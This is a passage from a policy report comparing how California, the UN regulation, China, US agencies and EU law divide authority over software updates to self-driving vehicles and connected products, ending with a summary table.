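California's rules for commercial deployment also cover self-driving cars that people buy or lease. The manufacturer must promise to update the driving system when safety requires it, and by the date any relevant traffic law changes. It must also keep the maps current and tell owners how to get the updates.

An owner can refuse an update, but the manufacturer must not let the car drive itself on public roads without it. The law therefore requires the manufacturer to disable self-driving remotely, but not the whole car.

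The rule protects other road users from cars with known faults. It also gives the manufacturer a great deal of power, because the duty begins once the manufacturer has "fully validated and released" an update, and the manufacturer decides when that is. An owner who thinks a new version drives worse than the old one has no right under this provision to keep the old one. Manufacturers must also tell buyers that the self-driving system can be used only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit, so owners who had done nothing wrong could lose self-driving because of a dispute between the manufacturer and the DMV.

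### Approval before the update or a recall after it

Most large car markets regulate software changes in one of two ways. Either an authority reviews certain changes before the manufacturer sends them, or the manufacturer decides what to send and the authority steps in when something proves dangerous.

UN Regulation 156, an international rule on vehicle software updates, takes the first approach. It came into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to new vehicles, including buses, since July 2024. A manufacturer must first show a national approval authority that it has a reliable system for managing updates. The authority's certificate lasts three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with them, and work out whether it affects anything the authority approved when it allowed that model on the road, such as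 the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before sending the update.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering. A vehicle whose update fails must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The user must be told what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime.

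These requirements don't give the owner a veto. If Ruter's Yutong bus received an update under this regulation, Ruter would be entitled to an explanation, but it would still need its own delay system or a contract term to keep the update out. The authority's veto is limited because the manufacturer first judges whether a change affects an approved feature. A manufacturer that wrongly classes a change as minor could send it without the authority seeing it. An update for a temporary street closure presumably needs no approval, since it doesn't change the approved systems.

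China gives the state a larger role. Since 2021, carmakers there have needed approval to add or update automated driving functions over the air. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that requires manufacturers to file updates with the authorities before sending them. An update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall, and manufacturers may not use an unannounced update to hide the defect. A mandatory national standard for software updates, similar in purpose to the UN regulation, has applied to new models since January 2026. Regulators can also act through permits, as they did when they froze licences nationwide after the Wuhan stoppage.

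A filing requirement gives the government notice of an upcoming change and an opportunity to object, while an approval requirement stops the update until an official agrees. Like a required co-signature, an approval requirement can delay an urgent repair. It also gives the government bargaining power, because a ministry can harm a company by holding up its update without accusing it of anything.

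In the United States, manufacturers generally decide for themselves whether their vehicles meet federal standards, and they don't need approval from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to issue an update. But when a manufacturer finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or poses an unreasonable safety risk, it must notify NHTSA and conduct a recall, even if it can fix the fault remotely overnight. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Smith calls recalls done remotely "virtual recalls" and argues that an easy fix doesn't make a fault less serious. Virtual recalls also reach more vehicles because owners don't have to visit a workshop, and Smith expects close to 100% of affected vehicles to be repaired.

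An update that only improves an already safe system is not a recall. The manufacturer makes the first decision about whether an update is a recall, much as it does under the UN regulation, and Smith expects more disputes over these decisions as software controls more of the car. A company that labels a repair as an improvement avoids the formal notice, and the public may never learn that the old version was dangerous. The label matters because recall notices put such details on record. The notices for Waymo's flooding and construction faults, for example, include when the company restricted its cars and how many it had to repair.

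NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to conduct one, though the manufacturer can contest the order in court. It also applies informal pressure. In July 2026 it told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that supporters say would set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

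### Rules based on where software comes from

The US Commerce Department's 2025 rule on connected vehicles restricts software based on who makes it, not on what any particular update does. From model year 2027, it bans the sale of passenger vehicles whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. A ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule doesn't cover vehicles above 10,000 pounds, such as Yutong's full-size buses.

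An exception in the rule shows how closely it targets the update channel. Manufacturers may keep using Chinese or Russian software written before March 17, 2026 in their cars, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. Someone else must then maintain the code, and engineers who didn't write it may be slower to find and fix its faults.

The Connected Vehicle Security Act, a bill in Congress, would put restrictions of this kind into a statute, so a later administration could no longer lift them by rewriting a Commerce Department rule.

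The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, keeps a list of products it considers a security threat. It added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made home routers in March 2026. New models of listed products cannot get the approval they need for sale in the United States, but people can keep using devices they already own.

Manufacturers need FCC permission for some changes to approved radio equipment, and the agency no longer allows such changes to products on the list. A strict reading of this rule could have stopped manufacturers from fixing security flaws in drones and routers that Americans had already bought, so the FCC waived it for updates that protect users, at first until early 2027. Without the waiver, the law would have much the same effect as a freeze attack. But the waiver also keeps open the channel that worried the FCC, because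 the foreign manufacturer still writes and signs the updates.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in critical sectors. An operator such as Movia would then no longer have to judge alone whether a bus manufacturer is too risky.

The case for origin rules is that technical tests like Ruter's can't show what a foreign government will order a supplier to do in a crisis. The main objection is that a replacement supplier may have the same access. A European company that took over the maintenance of a connected bus could still stop the bus through the battery system, and its government might be able to compel it to do so. The change may still be worthwhile if the city that owns the bus trusts that government more.

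### European duties to stop, withdraw and repair

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. People who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can order the same steps, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

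These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2026 and include asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

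Many of the fleets fall outside these duties. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Road vehicles remain under their own approval laws, which the EU may later adapt to reflect the Act's requirements. A robotaxi in Paris would therefore fall mainly under vehicle rules.

It is also unclear how a provider could disable a model that a customer hosts. A provider that wants to be sure of meeting the duty has a reason to build in a way to disable models remotely, the feature that worries buyers of buses and fighter jets.

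The Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software and a data connection, including robots such as Unitree's G1. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then provide free, securely distributed security updates throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products already sold.

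The Act gives users more say than the other laws discussed here. Manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, but they must also give users an easy way to opt out and let them postpone updates. Manufacturers must also separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible, so an owner could repair a flaw in a robot without accepting a new function that sends more data to the manufacturer. However, some owners will opt out and leave vulnerable machines connected to the internet.

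### Which laws divide the power?

A law divides update authority if it requires two parties to agree to an update. The UN regulation does this for changes to approved features, and so does China's approval requirement for automated driving. The Cyber Resilience Act divides authority between the manufacturer and the user. California's emergency orders and the US origin rule instead transfer a decision from one party to another. Such a transfer can be reasonable. A firefighter at a burning building is better placed than a distant company to know which street to close, and requiring a second approval would cause delay.

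None of the laws that divide authority over updates requires the vehicle to check for a regulator's signature before installing one. If a manufacturer, or a thief with its keys, sends an unapproved update, the vehicle will accept it, and the regulator can only investigate and punish afterwards. Threshold signing could make the vehicle require the regulator's approval too, but the regulator would then have to guard its own key and staff an office that can sign urgent repairs at night.

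| Jurisdiction and rule | Who may push the change | Who may order or approve it | Who may refuse or forbid it | Effect on update authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, emergency orders | The robotaxi company | Any emergency official can order it | Nobody, if the order is genuine | Moves one decision from companies to officials |
| California, permit restrictions | The robotaxi company | The DMV can order limits on area, roads, hours or fleet size | The company can demand a hearing | Moves decisions from companies to the state |
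| California, privately owned self-driving cars | The manufacturer | The manufacturer decides when an update is ready | The owner, by giving up self-driving | Moves power from owners to manufacturers |
| EU and others, UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer | An authority approves changes to approved features | The authority, for those changes | Divides it for some updates |
| China, filing and approval | The manufacturer | The state approves automated driving updates and receives filings for others | The state | Divides it between manufacturer and state |
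| United States, recalls | The manufacturer | NHTSA can order a remedy | The manufacturer can contest the order in court | Leaves it mostly with the manufacturer |
| United States, connected vehicle rule | Companies outside Chinese and Russian control | No approval of individual updates | The Commerce Department forbids the rest | Moves it to other suppliers |
| United States, FCC list | The foreign manufacturer, under a waiver | The FCC grants the waiver | The FCC, by ending the waiver | Gives the regulator a veto |
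| EU, AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | The provider | National authorities can order correction or withdrawal | Human overseers can stop the system | Divides the power to stop a system, but not the power to change it |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | The manufacturer | The law itself requires security updates | The user can opt out or postpone | Divides it between manufacturer and user |
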